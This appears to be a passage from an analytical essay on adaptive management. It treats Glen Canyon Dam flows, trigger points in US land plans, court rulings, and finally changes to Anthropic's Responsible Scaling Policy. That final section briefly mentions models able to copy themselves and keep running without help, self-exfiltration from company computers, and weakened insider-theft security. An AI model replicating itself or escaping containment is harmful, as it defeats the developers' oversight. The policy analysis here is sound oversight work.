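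Reclamation ran these flows from July to November 2024 and cooled about 60 miles of the river. In 2025 it aimed to cool only 30 miles, started later and planned to bypass less than a quarter as much water. It described the change as building on the first year's lessons. It had learned how much power generation it lost by running the flows, and it expected the smaller version to keep reducing the number of bass.

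The next winter brought the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. In spring 2026 Interior took emergency measures to protect the dam itself, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's 2026 impact statement. Pineda and Peterson (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, described the choice that followed as one between conserving the chub and sparing electricity customers the expense. The Washington Times (2026) put the cost of replacing the lost power at $25 million for the year. In May an association of utilities that distribute the dam's power wrote to the Secretary of the Interior asking him to reject the cool flows and any other release that bypassed the turbines, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

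By July the river was warm enough to trigger the flows, but KJZZ (2026), an Arizona radio station, found that Reclamation had not announced any. In August Reclamation refused to run them, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns under already strained system conditions" in an email that the Associated Press obtained and Newsday (2026) quoted. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reported in September that conditions had reached the scientific thresholds for releases to benefit both wildlife and recreation, but that the administration had decided against them.

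The decision may have been defensible. In October, Lake Powell was only nine feet above the level that Reclamation has promised to defend (Thompson 2026, *Colorado River Experts*). But the conflict was predictable. A low reservoir warms the river, which brings in the bass, and leaves the dam with less hydropower to give up. Drought therefore sets off this trigger when acting on it is most expensive, so an official with discretion will be under the greatest pressure to refuse in the years the rule was written for.

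### Critics and defenders

Susskind and colleagues thought the programme had failed well before any of this. Thirteen years after the programme began, the dam was still operating under the daily limits of 1996. The work group had no measurable goals and no agreed priorities. Environmental groups, tired of losing votes, went to court in 2006, 2007 and 2008, and a federal judge ordered the Fish and Wildlife Service to reconsider how it had assessed the dam's effect on the chub. Susskind and colleagues were especially critical of the floods, which they said had produced useful science. Because the information "did not modify operations at Glen Canyon Dam", they argued, there had been no adaptive management.

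Critics blamed the programme's design. Congress had not said which uses should come first. The Secretary chose the members, and the record does not explain the choices. The chair was always a government official rather than a professional mediator, and in January 2008 the chair went ahead with a proposed test without asking for the group's recommendation. Members had little say in the research, so they used its findings to argue for their own interests, with rafters citing the rebuilt sandbars and power companies the lost revenue. In April 2009 the states and the power companies voted against more floods, ostensibly because scientists should finish interpreting the last one first, an argument that a party happy with the present rule can make after every experiment.

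In *A critical assessment of collaborative adaptive management in practice*, Susskind, Camacho and Schenk (2012) again blamed poor procedure and called for clear overall goals. In 2010 they had also recommended a neutral mediator, written agreements, and research that the opposing parties design together. Those reforms would probably have improved the meetings, but it is less clear that they would have produced a decision because, as Susskind and his colleagues admit, even the best shared research cannot settle a conflict between people who want the same water for different things.

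The programme's admirers had lower expectations. Michael Gabaldon, who chaired the work group, called it one of the most successful in the world at reducing uncertainty through experiments. He said of the experiments in 2005 that "the fact that they have occurred at all is remarkable", which was a reasonable view given Walters's figures.

Melis and colleagues made the fullest defence. They were insiders, since Melis worked at the research centre and Walters had helped to build the programme's ecosystem model. They accepted that no field experiment had yet shown unambiguously what managers should do. In an earlier conference talk, *Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*, Walters had blamed inadequate monitoring and natural changes that coincided with the experiments. Only about half the 1995 predictions had proved correct, but Melis and colleagues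 considered finding that out a scientific success, even if it dismayed members who had expected the models to be right.

The founders of adaptive management wanted to compare policies by their results and did not much care whether anyone understood the mechanism. Melis and colleagues came to think this was too extreme. On a single river, with no experimental control and with water deliveries taking priority over the experimental design, the comparison is usually too weak to rely on alone, so managers also need to understand what caused the results.

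Events since 2010 have given each side some support. The critics' claim that nothing learned had changed the dam's operation stopped being true with the flood protocol of 2012, and Interior adopted a new 20-year operating plan in 2016. The critics had also overstated the science when they wrote that the floods greatly benefited the chub. The Geological Survey found it hard to say why the population had grown. But they were right that nobody had settled how much hydropower to give up to protect the canyon, and the decisions of 2026 depended on that question. At a meeting early that year, members of the programme's technical group agreed that chub numbers were improving and that sand, cultural sites and vegetation were in decline, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's summary. After 30 years, the programme had not reversed the loss of sand, which its most famous experiments were meant to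 do.

Participants can also bypass a process when they expect to lose. On the Missouri River, after decades of lawsuits and fights in Congress, legislators authorised a committee of federal, state, tribal and private representatives to advise on the recovery of endangered species. Johnson and Pine credit the committee with bringing in social and economic concerns, and say that independent scientific review built enough trust to advance recommendations for adaptive management. But some participants worked outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme could do. Similarly, the power distributors at Glen Canyon had seats in the work group, but in their 2026 letter they took their case to the official who would make the decision.

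### Modelling in place of experiment

Most programmes never produced a result to dispute. In seven of Walters's cases, managers built a first model, found that they could not use it to determine which policy was best, and then paid for more data and a bigger model. At one workshop, an agency official called the simple models "toy models" that "real models" would eventually replace, though Walters thought "real model" was a contradiction in terms.

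More detail does not necessarily make a prediction better. A model of a fish population multiplies a chain of rates:

young fish = adults × eggs per adult × egg survival × fry survival × juvenile survival

An error in any one of these causes a proportional error in the prediction. If each of the three survival rates is 20 per cent too high, the prediction is about 73 per cent too high, because 1.2³ ≈ 1.73. Breaking survival down further by place and season adds more rates, each estimated from less data.

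Past data are often not enough to choose between models either. Wading birds declined in the Florida Everglades after engineers drained land and changed the flow of water, and a detailed model can reproduce the decline from those causes alone. But the birds may also have moved to better nesting sites on the Atlantic coast, or suffered from changes in the nearby estuary. Models built on any of these explanations could fit the record but would give different predictions about whether restoring the water would bring the birds back, so somebody would have to change the water flow to find out.

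Models are still useful for ruling out explanations. On the Kootenai River, which flows through Montana and British Columbia, young sturgeon stopped surviving after a dam was built upstream. Walters and a colleague showed that a loss of backwaters would have caused the failure many years earlier than it began, and a loss of nutrients would have caused it several years later. Reduced summer flows fitted the dates. This finding could save managers from paying for fertiliser or new backwaters that would not have helped the sturgeon. At Glen Canyon, though, some members of the programme kept supporting funding for the ecosystem model because they hoped it would one day make field tests unnecessary. Melis and colleagues thought this hopeless, because a new policy pushes the river into conditions for which no data exist.

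### Paying to find out

Monitoring an experiment costs more than monitoring routine operations because someone has to measure several treatments, often for a decade or two before fish populations fully respond. Agencies tend to save money by shrinking the experiment. From 2003 to 2005, managers at Glen Canyon increased the fluctuation in winter releases to kill trout eggs, but nobody collected any data in the final year.

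As on the Fraser River, the case for an experiment depends partly on how much weight future benefits get. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a $1 million benefit in 20 years is worth about $554,000 today. Walters found that experiments seldom look worthwhile at that rate or above. He suggested cheaper ways of collecting data, such as paying local divers to count fish on the Great Barrier Reef, but found that most agencies preferred a smaller experiment to an unfamiliar method.

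But cost is sometimes an excuse for not experimenting. On the Columbia River, managers released extra water each spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost power. Nobody knew whether it worked, and nobody was likely to find out, because hatcheries, habitat and ocean conditions were changing too. Walters proposed varying the extra water from year to year, or turning it on and off in two-year blocks. This would have cost less and shown more clearly whether the releases worked.

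### Why officials avoid admitting uncertainty

Officials often told Walters that they had to present a policy with confidence or lose credibility with politicians and other agencies. Their fear had some basis. If fisheries scientists give a wide range for the size of a stock, fishing interests push for the top of the range, so the scientists report a narrower range than their data justify. But an agency that has told everyone a policy will work can hardly propose to test it.

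Waiting is also safer for the person in charge. A large change brings immediate complaints and risks public embarrassment, while delay brings milder complaints that a promise of further research can usually calm. The problem may also go away or pass to a successor. Walters called waiting a rational choice and concluded that better analysis would often be wasted on people who had good reasons not to act on it.

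Businesses face a similar choice. Nuclear plants on the Hudson River drew in and killed young fish, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost as much as $1 billion. For several million dollars a year, the plants could instead have scheduled their refuelling shutdowns for the same years, so that scientists could compare years of high and low fish losses. Even a 10 per cent chance that a court or legislature would order the towers meant an expected cost of around $100 million, far more than a year of the experiment. But nobody could show that the chance was 10 per cent, and the experiment might have strengthened the case for the towers.

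### Who benefits from a stalled programme

Glen Canyon's power users had the clearest motive for capture, and their record in the work group suggests that they succeeded there. They could often assemble two-thirds of the votes, which they used to oppose floods. But the group was only advisory, and the 2008 flood went ahead. When officials refused a flood in 2026, they gave the reason that the power distributors had urged in a letter, but the reservoir was so low that year that they might have refused anyway. There is therefore a strong case that the power users captured the work group, and a weaker one that they captured the department.

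Walters found experimental planning hardest in places like the Everglades and the Columbia, where several agencies had overlapping powers and almost any change threatened a programme that one of them wanted to protect. Experiments did happen where a single agency led and a few dedicated people kept the work going.

Scientists were part of the problem too. Walters complained that for every relationship nobody could measure, some researcher would offer to measure it for a large enough grant, and that administrators could not tell which offers were nonsense until several projects had failed. Field experiments threaten such grants because they can show the overall effect of a policy without anyone studying each step in between. Walters specialised in these experiments, so he had a stake in the argument. Still, long research programmes suited agencies that wanted to postpone a decision.

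Environmental groups did not always support experiments either. In Australia they bitterly opposed a plan to test the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef, because they wanted more of the reef closed and thought computer models could answer the question. On many rivers the worst disputes were between people who valued different wildlife. On the Kootenai, for example, higher spring flows would help the sturgeon but harm a popular trout fishery. Walters feared that managers would compromise on flows large enough to hurt the trout but too small to save the sturgeon.

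The incentives that Johnson and Pine blame for such failures also affect who runs an agency. Agencies that prize caution and compliance tend to promote cautious and compliant people, who then choose their successors, so over time the leadership becomes less suited to learning. Elections and lawsuits add to the problem, because a new administration can override a decision rule that everyone had accepted. In an emergency such as the arrival of bass below Glen Canyon Dam, officials may want a single authoritative forecast instead of competing hypotheses.

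Their argument comes from long experience and fits what Walters saw, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Reclamation belong to the same department, yet the Service has followed its duck frameworks for three decades. One difference is that the duck managers began with an objective they could put into a formula, while nobody has ever stated how much electricity a population of chub is worth. The duck programme's rule has also been easier to follow. It has produced a liberal mallard season every year, so it has seldom required hunters to give anything up, whereas at Glen Canyon somebody loses money whenever officials act on a trigger.

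## Trigger points in US land management and how courts treated them

Officials at Glen Canyon Dam agreed on thresholds in advance but could still decline to act when the river reached them. Many plans for America's public forests, rangeland and gas fields give officials the same discretion. Environmental groups have challenged many of these plans in court, so judges have had to decide how firmly a plan must commit officials to act.

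### Flexibility and assurance

Since 1993 every major federal resource agency has committed to adaptive management, and the freedom to change course quickly attracted many of them. The US Forest Service went furthest in its 2005 and 2008 planning rules, which made forest plans "strategic and aspirational", exempted them from advance study of their environmental effects, and dropped a standard requiring the Service to keep wildlife populations viable. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, Ruhl and Fischman (2010) counted more than twenty references to adaptive management in the preamble to the 2008 rule. The rule itself mentioned it only twice, to define the term and to declare that planning was adaptive, and did not explain how to do it. Environmental groups sued, and courts blocked both versions.

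Critics suspected that agencies were using the vocabulary of learning to escape their obligations. Holly Doremus, a law professor, warned in 2001 that adaptive management could become a smokescreen for avoiding responsibility. Almost everyone else with an interest in public land wanted assurance too. Timber companies wanted a predictable supply, ranchers secure grazing, and private landowners a promise that the government would not return with new demands. Doremus suggested that agencies and the parties they regulate agree beforehand on the steps to take if monitoring showed a decline. The agency could still respond to new information, and everyone would know roughly how.

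Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, call such a commitment a trigger and sort triggers by traffic-light colour. A red trigger marks a legal limit that nobody may cross. A yellow trigger marks damage to a protected resource and calls for more mitigation, a different method or slower extraction. A green trigger marks conditions good enough for more development.

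### Six plans with triggers

Schultz and Nie examined six cases, which between them involved all four of the main federal land agencies:

| Plan | Example of a trigger | Response in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon and the Columbia River dams | Four-year average of wild adult fish falls to a level with less than a 10 per cent likelihood on past data | Measures on dam operation, predators, fishing and hatcheries |
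| Pinedale Anticline gas field, Wyoming | Mule deer decline by 15 per cent | The agency picks a measure from a list |
| Plum Creek company timberland | Streams warm by 1°C after logging | Stronger protection for the banks |
| Wolves in Idaho | More than 20 breeding pairs | The state may allow hunting |
| Elk in Rocky Mountain National Park | Vegetation has not improved after five years | More fencing, moving elk, fertility control, possibly wolves |
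| Northwest Forest Plan | Surveyors find a protected species before logging | Protection of the site |

Most of these are contingency plans. If the deer decline, the agency takes steps to help them, but it need not find out why they declined, so it may keep paying for a remedy that does not address the cause. The elk plan comes closest to adaptive management as ecologists understand it, because the park compares fenced plots with unfenced ones and can partly tell how the elk affect the plants.

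The triggers also vary widely in strength. Plum Creek promised to fence all of its badly damaged stream banks within nine years. If it had fenced less than half of them by the sixth year, the prescribed response was to fence faster and meet the original nine-year deadline. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz 2011), an earlier report on eight cases, found the same range, from detailed, legally binding commitments to vague ones that only opened a discussion of options.

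The Northwest Forest Plan, which has covered about 24 million acres since 1994, had a trigger that limited logging in practice. The plan was meant to allow logging while protecting the northern spotted owl and hundreds of other species. It had no trigger based on the number of owls, because the scientists who designed the monitoring thought the problem was too complex to solve at the time. But agencies had to survey for some species before disturbing the ground. Jack Ward Thomas, who chaired the team behind the plan, recalled that when surveyors found a protected species, the agencies usually dropped the timber sale. He gave this as one reason the forests produced far less timber than his team had predicted. In 2004 the Bush administration tried to abolish the survey requirement, but a judge overturned the change because the agencies had not properly analysed its consequences.

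### Mule deer on the Pinedale Anticline

The Pinedale Anticline lies in Wyoming's upper Green River valley, where mule deer, pronghorn and sage grouse share the land with one of the West's large natural gas developments. In 2000 the Bureau of Land Management, the Interior Department agency that leases the land, approved a plan that was its first attempt at adaptive management in oil and gas. Conservation groups came to see the plan as a clear failure, because the Bureau did not carry out some of the protective measures as they had expected and made "adaptive" adjustments that allowed more drilling.

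In 2008 the Bureau tried again and added triggers. Its table, called a wildlife monitoring and mitigation matrix, listed the changes it would watch for in each species and the responses it could choose from. For mule deer, the trigger was a decline of 15 per cent, in one year or cumulatively, relative to a reference area. The Bureau used a reference area because a hard winter kills deer everywhere, and it wanted to detect losses specific to the gas field. If the decline reached the trigger, the Bureau had to choose a response from the table. It could improve habitat on or off the site, buy land or conservation easements, buy out leases, or arrange for companies to suspend leases voluntarily. The three largest operators, Ultra, Shell and Questar, provided $36 million for monitoring and mitigation.

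The plan also had a green trigger. Companies could drill intensively in a core area while leases around it stayed closed. After five years, the Bureau would consider opening an outer lease only if the companies had restored a comparable area in the core to working habitat, with enough forage and stable animal populations.

The Wilderness Society, a conservation group, thought the table could become a model for other gas fields, but it objected that the Bureau measured the deer decline from 2006, six years after drilling had intensified. If a herd had fallen from 1,000 animals when drilling began to 700 in the baseline year, it would not show a 15 per cent decline until it reached 595, about 40 per cent below its original size. The Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership, a hunters' and anglers' group, accused the Bureau of choosing the date so that the earlier losses would not count.

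Critics also objected that the Bureau's definition of the herd combined the Pinedale deer with a larger herd from the surrounding county. If the deer near the wells were a fifth of the combined total, half of them could die and the count would fall by only 10 per cent.

The gas companies had developed the matrix and had a large part in writing the monitoring contracts. The Partnership argued in court that the responses were little more than recommendations, and that drilling would change only if the companies agreed. In 2010 a federal judge in Washington upheld the plan. The Partnership had relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the effects of a major action before taking it. They must also discuss how they could reduce the damage, but they need not guarantee that they will.

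By then researchers had found that the herd was less than half the size it had been in 2001. Schultz and Nie concluded that this had set off the trigger. When they wrote, the Bureau had not yet shown how it would respond, and some observers were treating its decision as a test of adaptive management. Even full compliance might not have slowed the drilling, though. The Bureau had to choose a response from the plan's list, but it could have improved habitat somewhere else and left the gas wells, the suspected cause of the decline, until last.

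### Where to set the value

The widest disagreement in the six cases was over wolves. Montana and Idaho built their triggers on a federal recovery goal of 30 breeding pairs and 300 wolves across the northern Rockies. Environmental groups cited research suggesting that the region's wolf population needed to number 2,000 to 5,000 to stay genetically healthy. The parties disagreed about the biology and about which side to favor when the biology was uncertain, and monitoring cannot settle the second question.

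Triggers set close to the point of serious harm leave too little time to act. Oregon complained that the Columbia River plan's triggers would not be tripped until salmon had already declined dangerously. Habitat loss can take years to show up in animal numbers, and some losses are irreversible. Schultz and Nie therefore recommend a series of triggers, with early ones that lead to modest changes and a last one at the legal limit. The Columbia plan had a simple version of this, with an early warning when the four-year average of salmon numbers fell below a 20 per cent likelihood and stronger measures at 10 per cent.

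An early trigger will also produce more false alarms. Suppose a count varies by about 20 per cent from year to year for reasons unrelated to the project, and the trigger is a 15 per cent fall. If the variation follows a normal curve, a healthy population will set off the trigger in about 23 per cent of years, and one that has fallen by 30 per cent will set it off in only 77 per cent. Averaging four independent annual counts halves the variation, which cuts false alarms to about 7 per cent and raises the detection rate to 93 per cent. But the average takes four years to reflect the whole decline. In the first year it would be down by only 7.5 per cent, and the chance of detection would be 23 per cent.

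An agency that demands firm statistical proof before acting is therefore choosing who bears the risk. The Pacific Rivers Council, a conservation group, made this criticism of the Plum Creek plan, which started by assuming that logging was doing no harm. Scientists had to find a clear trend in a small sample from a very noisy system before the company had to change anything.

A warning level also needs a limit above it. In Yellowstone, the National Park Service allowed up to 720 snowmobiles a day under a temporary plan with thresholds for noise and air quality. Monitoring showed that snowmobiles exceeded these thresholds several times. When environmental groups challenged the plan that followed, the Service replied that the thresholds were only warnings and did not mark unacceptable damage. The distinction was reasonable, but the Service had never explained what level of damage would be unacceptable,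 and it lost the case in 2008.

### Who measures, and who can insist on action

Pinedale's critics distrusted the data partly because the companies had helped arrange the monitoring. The same problem arises when an AI developer tests its own models against its own capability thresholds. Agencies are not neutral either. Doremus pointed out that officials tend to read ambiguous evidence as supporting what they were already doing. Schultz and Nie recommend an oversight board with members from several parties, so that nobody with a stake in the result controls the monitoring alone.

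Often nobody monitors at all. Habitat conservation plans let landowners harm some protected animals in exchange for conservation work, and a review found that barely half of these plans had clear monitoring programmes. Monitoring the Northwest Forest Plan cost more than $50 million over ten years, and such spending is usually among the first things an agency cuts.

The effect of missing data depends on what happens by default. In 2006 the Bureau of Land Management proposed not to correct a rancher's grazing practices until monitoring showed that a change was necessary, but it did not have enough money or staff for even minimal monitoring. Under that rule, a rancher could have continued the same practices indefinitely. If renewing the lease had required good monitoring results, the lack of data would have stopped the grazing.

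This default became more important after the Supreme Court's decision in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The Bureau had promised in a land use plan to monitor off-road vehicles in part of Utah and close the area to them if warranted. Environmental groups sued because it had not kept the promise. The Court ruled that such a plan is generally a statement of priorities, and that a broad promise to monitor is not specific enough for judges to enforce. An agency could still bind itself by writing a clear commitment, but the Court gave little guidance on how clear it had to be.

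Judges have been more willing to intervene when an agency must monitor before it can take an action it wants to take. Environmental groups successfully challenged grazing leases that the Bureau had approved without first doing the monitoring its own plan required. The surveys in the Northwest Forest Plan also worked because an agency that skipped them risked losing the timber sale. The US Army has gone further and made its mitigation commitments binding by regulation. It may not start a project until it has funded the promised measures or analysed what will happen without them.

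### What judges found missing

In May 2010, Ruhl and Fischman searched for federal court decisions containing the phrase "adaptive management" and found 120. Of these, 69 concerned environmental or natural resource management, and in 31 the judges considered whether the adaptive approach was lawful. The government lost more than half of those 31 cases, a poor record given how much American courts usually defer to agencies.

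Judges generally praised the theory of adaptive management, and some took care not to discourage agencies from using it, so the count does not mean that they disliked it. Some of the losses had other causes. In California's Sierra Nevada, for example, the Forest Service lost because it had considered too few alternatives, while its adaptive programme survived. The Service had also often lost before, winning only 57.6 per cent of 729 earlier cases about its land management.

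Courts usually objected to vagueness. Plans lacked measurable objectives, did not specify which results would lead to a change, or did not commit the agency to act when those results arrived. Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, extended the survey to opinions published by the start of 2015 and found much the same gaps.

These gaps are typical of what Ruhl and Fischman call a/m-lite. Such plans almost never contain a hypothesis that monitoring could disprove, and many have no organised way of learning. In the milder cases, an agency monitors conditions and makes small corrections, which may be enough if the possible outcomes do not differ much. In the most extreme cases, it just promises to deal with problems as they arise. For instance, a 2008 federal rule requires developers who destroy wetlands to submit an adaptive management plan for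 the replacement wetlands. The developer and a local Army Corps of Engineers official work out the actual measures after something has gone wrong.

Courts can reject the vaguest plans, but they cannot make an agency run an experiment, because no general law requires one. Winning in court also doesn't show that a plan is good. At the National Elk Refuge in Wyoming, the government chose an "adaptive management" option that would wean elk off winter feeding and reduce the herd from about 13,000 to 11,000. A judge upheld the plan in 2010, even though it promised a structured framework of criteria for ending the feeding without describing the framework or the criteria.

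Large plans did better in court than small ones. Four programmes, two for forests and two for rivers, accounted for about half of the litigation, and the agencies running them won fairly often. A large area gives managers more ways to compensate for damage in one place, and lets them treat parts of it differently and compare the results. The Northwest and Sierra Nevada forest plans were among the few before the courts that did this to test hypotheses. Large plans also tend to attract special funding from Congress.

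The statute a plaintiff sued under mattered at least as much. NEPA requires an agency to study the likely damage before acting, so a loosely drafted response can be lawful if the agency has done that, as at Pinedale. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. An agency relying on future adjustments to meet that standard has to show that it will make them.

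### The delta smelt

The delta smelt is a small fish that lives where the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet in California. Federal and state agencies pump water from this delta for farms and for tens of millions of people. After the government listed the smelt under the Endangered Species Act, the water agencies needed a formal opinion from the Fish and Wildlife Service on whether their operations would jeopardise the fish. The Service concluded that they would not, partly because an adaptive process would protect it if conditions worsened. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged that conclusion in *NRDC v. Kempthorne*.

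The process had many triggers. Biologists filled in a "risk assessment matrix" using measures such as the previous year's fish count and the estimated length of the spawning season. When a value reached its trigger, a working group could meet if its members thought it necessary. The group would consider changes to the pumping and decide whether to recommend any. A separate team of managers would then decide whether to accept the recommendation.

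Each step was reasonable, but together they made action uncertain. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the group would meet, and then the same chance that it would recommend a change, that the managers would accept it, and that the operators would carry it out in time. The chance that a trigger would change the pumping would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

In 2007 Judge Oliver Wanger rejected the opinion. Following an earlier case about an Army base in Arizona, he held that protective measures must be "reasonably specific, certain to occur, and capable of implementation", with deadlines or other enforceable obligations. The smelt plan guaranteed a procedure but no particular outcome. Wanger found nothing in the record to ensure that the agencies would protect the fish, though he did not accuse them of intending to neglect it.

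A year later he ruled on a plan for salmon affected by the same dams and pumps. One of its triggers was a water temperature of 56°F in part of the river system. If the operators could not keep the water that cool, they had to look for other ways to comply and reopen consultation with the federal fisheries agency before deciding on the year's water deliveries. He sent the plan as a whole back to the agency for other reasons but upheld its adaptive management. Both plans had numeric triggers that led to discussion, but under the salmon plan the discussion had to take place before the operators could decide on water deliveries, which they had to do each year.

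Wanger also compared the smelt plan with one for building on farmland near Sacramento. The farmland plan was less elaborate than the smelt matrix, but its adaptive provisions had survived in court because it set numerical objectives and required definite measures, such as buying land for conservation.

The Fish and Wildlife Service issued a new opinion on the smelt in 2008. A court noted the next year that the opinion's adaptive procedure gave the Service the final word on which flows to impose. The lawsuit had therefore changed both who controlled the process and how firmly the plan was worded.

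Other agencies learned more slowly. After a court rejected their 2008 opinion on the Columbia River dams, they added the salmon triggers described above. Environmental groups and Oregon objected that the "rapid response" measures were only possibilities, and that reaching a trigger would mostly lead to more studies. In 2011 Judge James Redden rejected the revised opinion too, mainly because the agencies had not identified specific measures for the years after 2013. He accepted that they could modify a list of actions as they learned, but wrote that they could not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

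Appeals judges have sometimes been less strict. In 2009 a district judge put Yellowstone's grizzly bears back under federal protection, partly because nobody could enforce the plans for managing them once protection ended. Two years later an appeals court reversed that part of the ruling but kept the bears protected because a pine whose seeds they eat was declining.

### A separate procedure for adaptive decisions

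American administrative law assumes that an agency debates a decision in public, makes it, and then defends it in court. Ruhl and Fischman compare this to flipping a switch, whereas adaptive management is like repeatedly adjusting a dial. An agency would spend most of its time on paperwork if it repeated the full procedure for every adjustment, but if it never did, it could change a plan completely without telling anyone.

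Under NEPA, agencies can already avoid some repeated work by preparing a broad study for a large programme and then shorter ones for individual projects. If the broad study covers a range of possible adjustments, managers can usually make changes within that range without a new study. In 1999 a court ruled that new scientific findings about water quality and wildlife did not by themselves require a new study of the Northwest Forest Plan, because the plan had allowed for new information.

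The red tree vole, a small rodent that spotted owls eat, was protected under the forest plan, which anticipated that about five years of data would be needed before that protection was reconsidered. The Bureau of Land Management reduced the protection after the first annual review, in 2002, and ended it the following year, both times without a new environmental study. It argued that the plan had always contemplated such changes. An appeals court disagreed in 2006, reasoning that if this were enough, an agency could avoid the law by writing a plan that contemplated almost anything.

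In a 2014 article, Craig and Ruhl proposed a more general solution, a model law that would create a separate track for the decisions best suited to adaptive management, which they thought were a minority. Broadly, the public would comment on an adaptive plan and courts would review it at the outset. The agency could then adjust its actions within the plan under lighter procedures.

One objection is that this would weaken public participation and finality, two of the main things administrative law protects. An adjustment may matter more to the people affected than the original plan did, and few of them will follow a technical programme for years in case it changes. Conservation groups already had this complaint about habitat conservation plans. In 1999 Defenders of Wildlife protested that citizens could comment on a plan but rarely took part in the negotiations, and had no continuing role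 once it was in force.

Companies, by contrast, worry that their obligations will keep growing after they have invested based on a permit. During the drafting of the wetlands rule, one commenter proposed that developers who had made a good-faith effort should owe nothing further except a longer period of monitoring. The Corps rejected the proposal, although it agreed that developers did not have to anticipate every possible problem.

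Ruhl and Fischman found that nobody had brought either complaint to court as a challenge to adaptive management, and predicted that lawsuits would follow if agencies stretched the method too far. They wanted Congress to require measurable goals, testable hypotheses and stated criteria for judging the results, and to set aside money for monitoring in advance. Those requirements would make a lighter procedure safer, because the public and the courts would at least know what they were approving. Under Craig and Ruhl's scheme, a judge could still have rejected the smelt plan at the start for the reasons Wanger gave.

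The vole case would have been harder, because the Bureau considered the change an adjustment while the judges considered it a new plan. The duck programme deals with this problem by making it easier for officials to tighten a hunting season than to relax one. Conservation groups would probably welcome the same rule on public land. Gas companies would have less reason to, because they would be investing in wells under a permit that the agency could tighten quickly but loosen only slowly.

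## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Congress sets limits for the agencies that manage American public land, and judges can reject a plan that commits an agency to nothing. Anthropic has much more freedom because its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The company chose the thresholds, tests its own models against them, decides what the results mean and can rewrite the whole document. It does record what it changes and why. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers all nine versions since September 2023.

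### The promise of 2023

When Anthropic wrote the first version of the policy, language models were essentially chat programs. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had expected later models to bring dangers it could describe only roughly. It had therefore made a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the *model weights*. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to run a copy. Anthropic would not train or deploy such a model until the safeguards were ready.

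Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic meant the threat of a pause to influence its own staff as well as people outside the company. If a missing safeguard could delay a launch, everyone who wanted the launch had a reason to help finish the safeguard. Anthropic also hoped that other developers would copy the policy, that people would accept that the danger was real once a model reached a threshold, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

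A threshold is useful only if the company notices in time that a model is approaching it. Anthropic planned to run its full tests each time a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that level.

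### Longer intervals and a softer trigger

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic had also not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had created much risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking and a more flexible policy.

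Version 2.0, published in October 2024, made the policy more flexible. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the old deadline had pushed staff to put frequent tests ahead of good ones. The fourfold rule stayed, so a large jump in training would still prompt a test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it could not predict performance precisely enough to know whether it was keeping to it. Anthropic based these changes on experience, but it had mostly learned that its own rules were hard to follow. An agency that misses a monitoring deadline and then doubles the interval may be right about the quality of the data, but it has also reduced its own workload.

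Anthropic also softened a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. The first version of the policy required them for any model capable of *autonomous replication and adaptation*, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. In 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require the safeguards. It explained that it had chosen the original threshold as a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were, and now believed that this level of capability did not call for ASL-3. The new view may well be correct, but the changelog does not cite any test result that led to it.

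Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development, and it replaced its list of fixed tests with a duty to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, so a lack of evidence now counts against the company. But Anthropic also dropped the requirement that its board approve tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the new text, pointed out a less visible loss, which is that the new policy covered only security against thieves, while the old one had aimed at containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's computers.

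### What happened when a threshold came close

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It now considered this needlessly complicated, because dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it put ASL-3 safeguards in place, at about the time the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4.

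Also in May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously required Anthropic to defend against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic could meet it without being able to stop a capable employee from stealing a model. The company argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway.

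The argument is reasonable up to a point, although a thief who leaked the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards. The timing makes the argument harder to accept, since Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month it had to start meeting it. In the changelog, Anthropic justified the change by reasoning about likely attackers, without any new findings about them. Cost seems the most likely motive, though Anthropic did not cite it.

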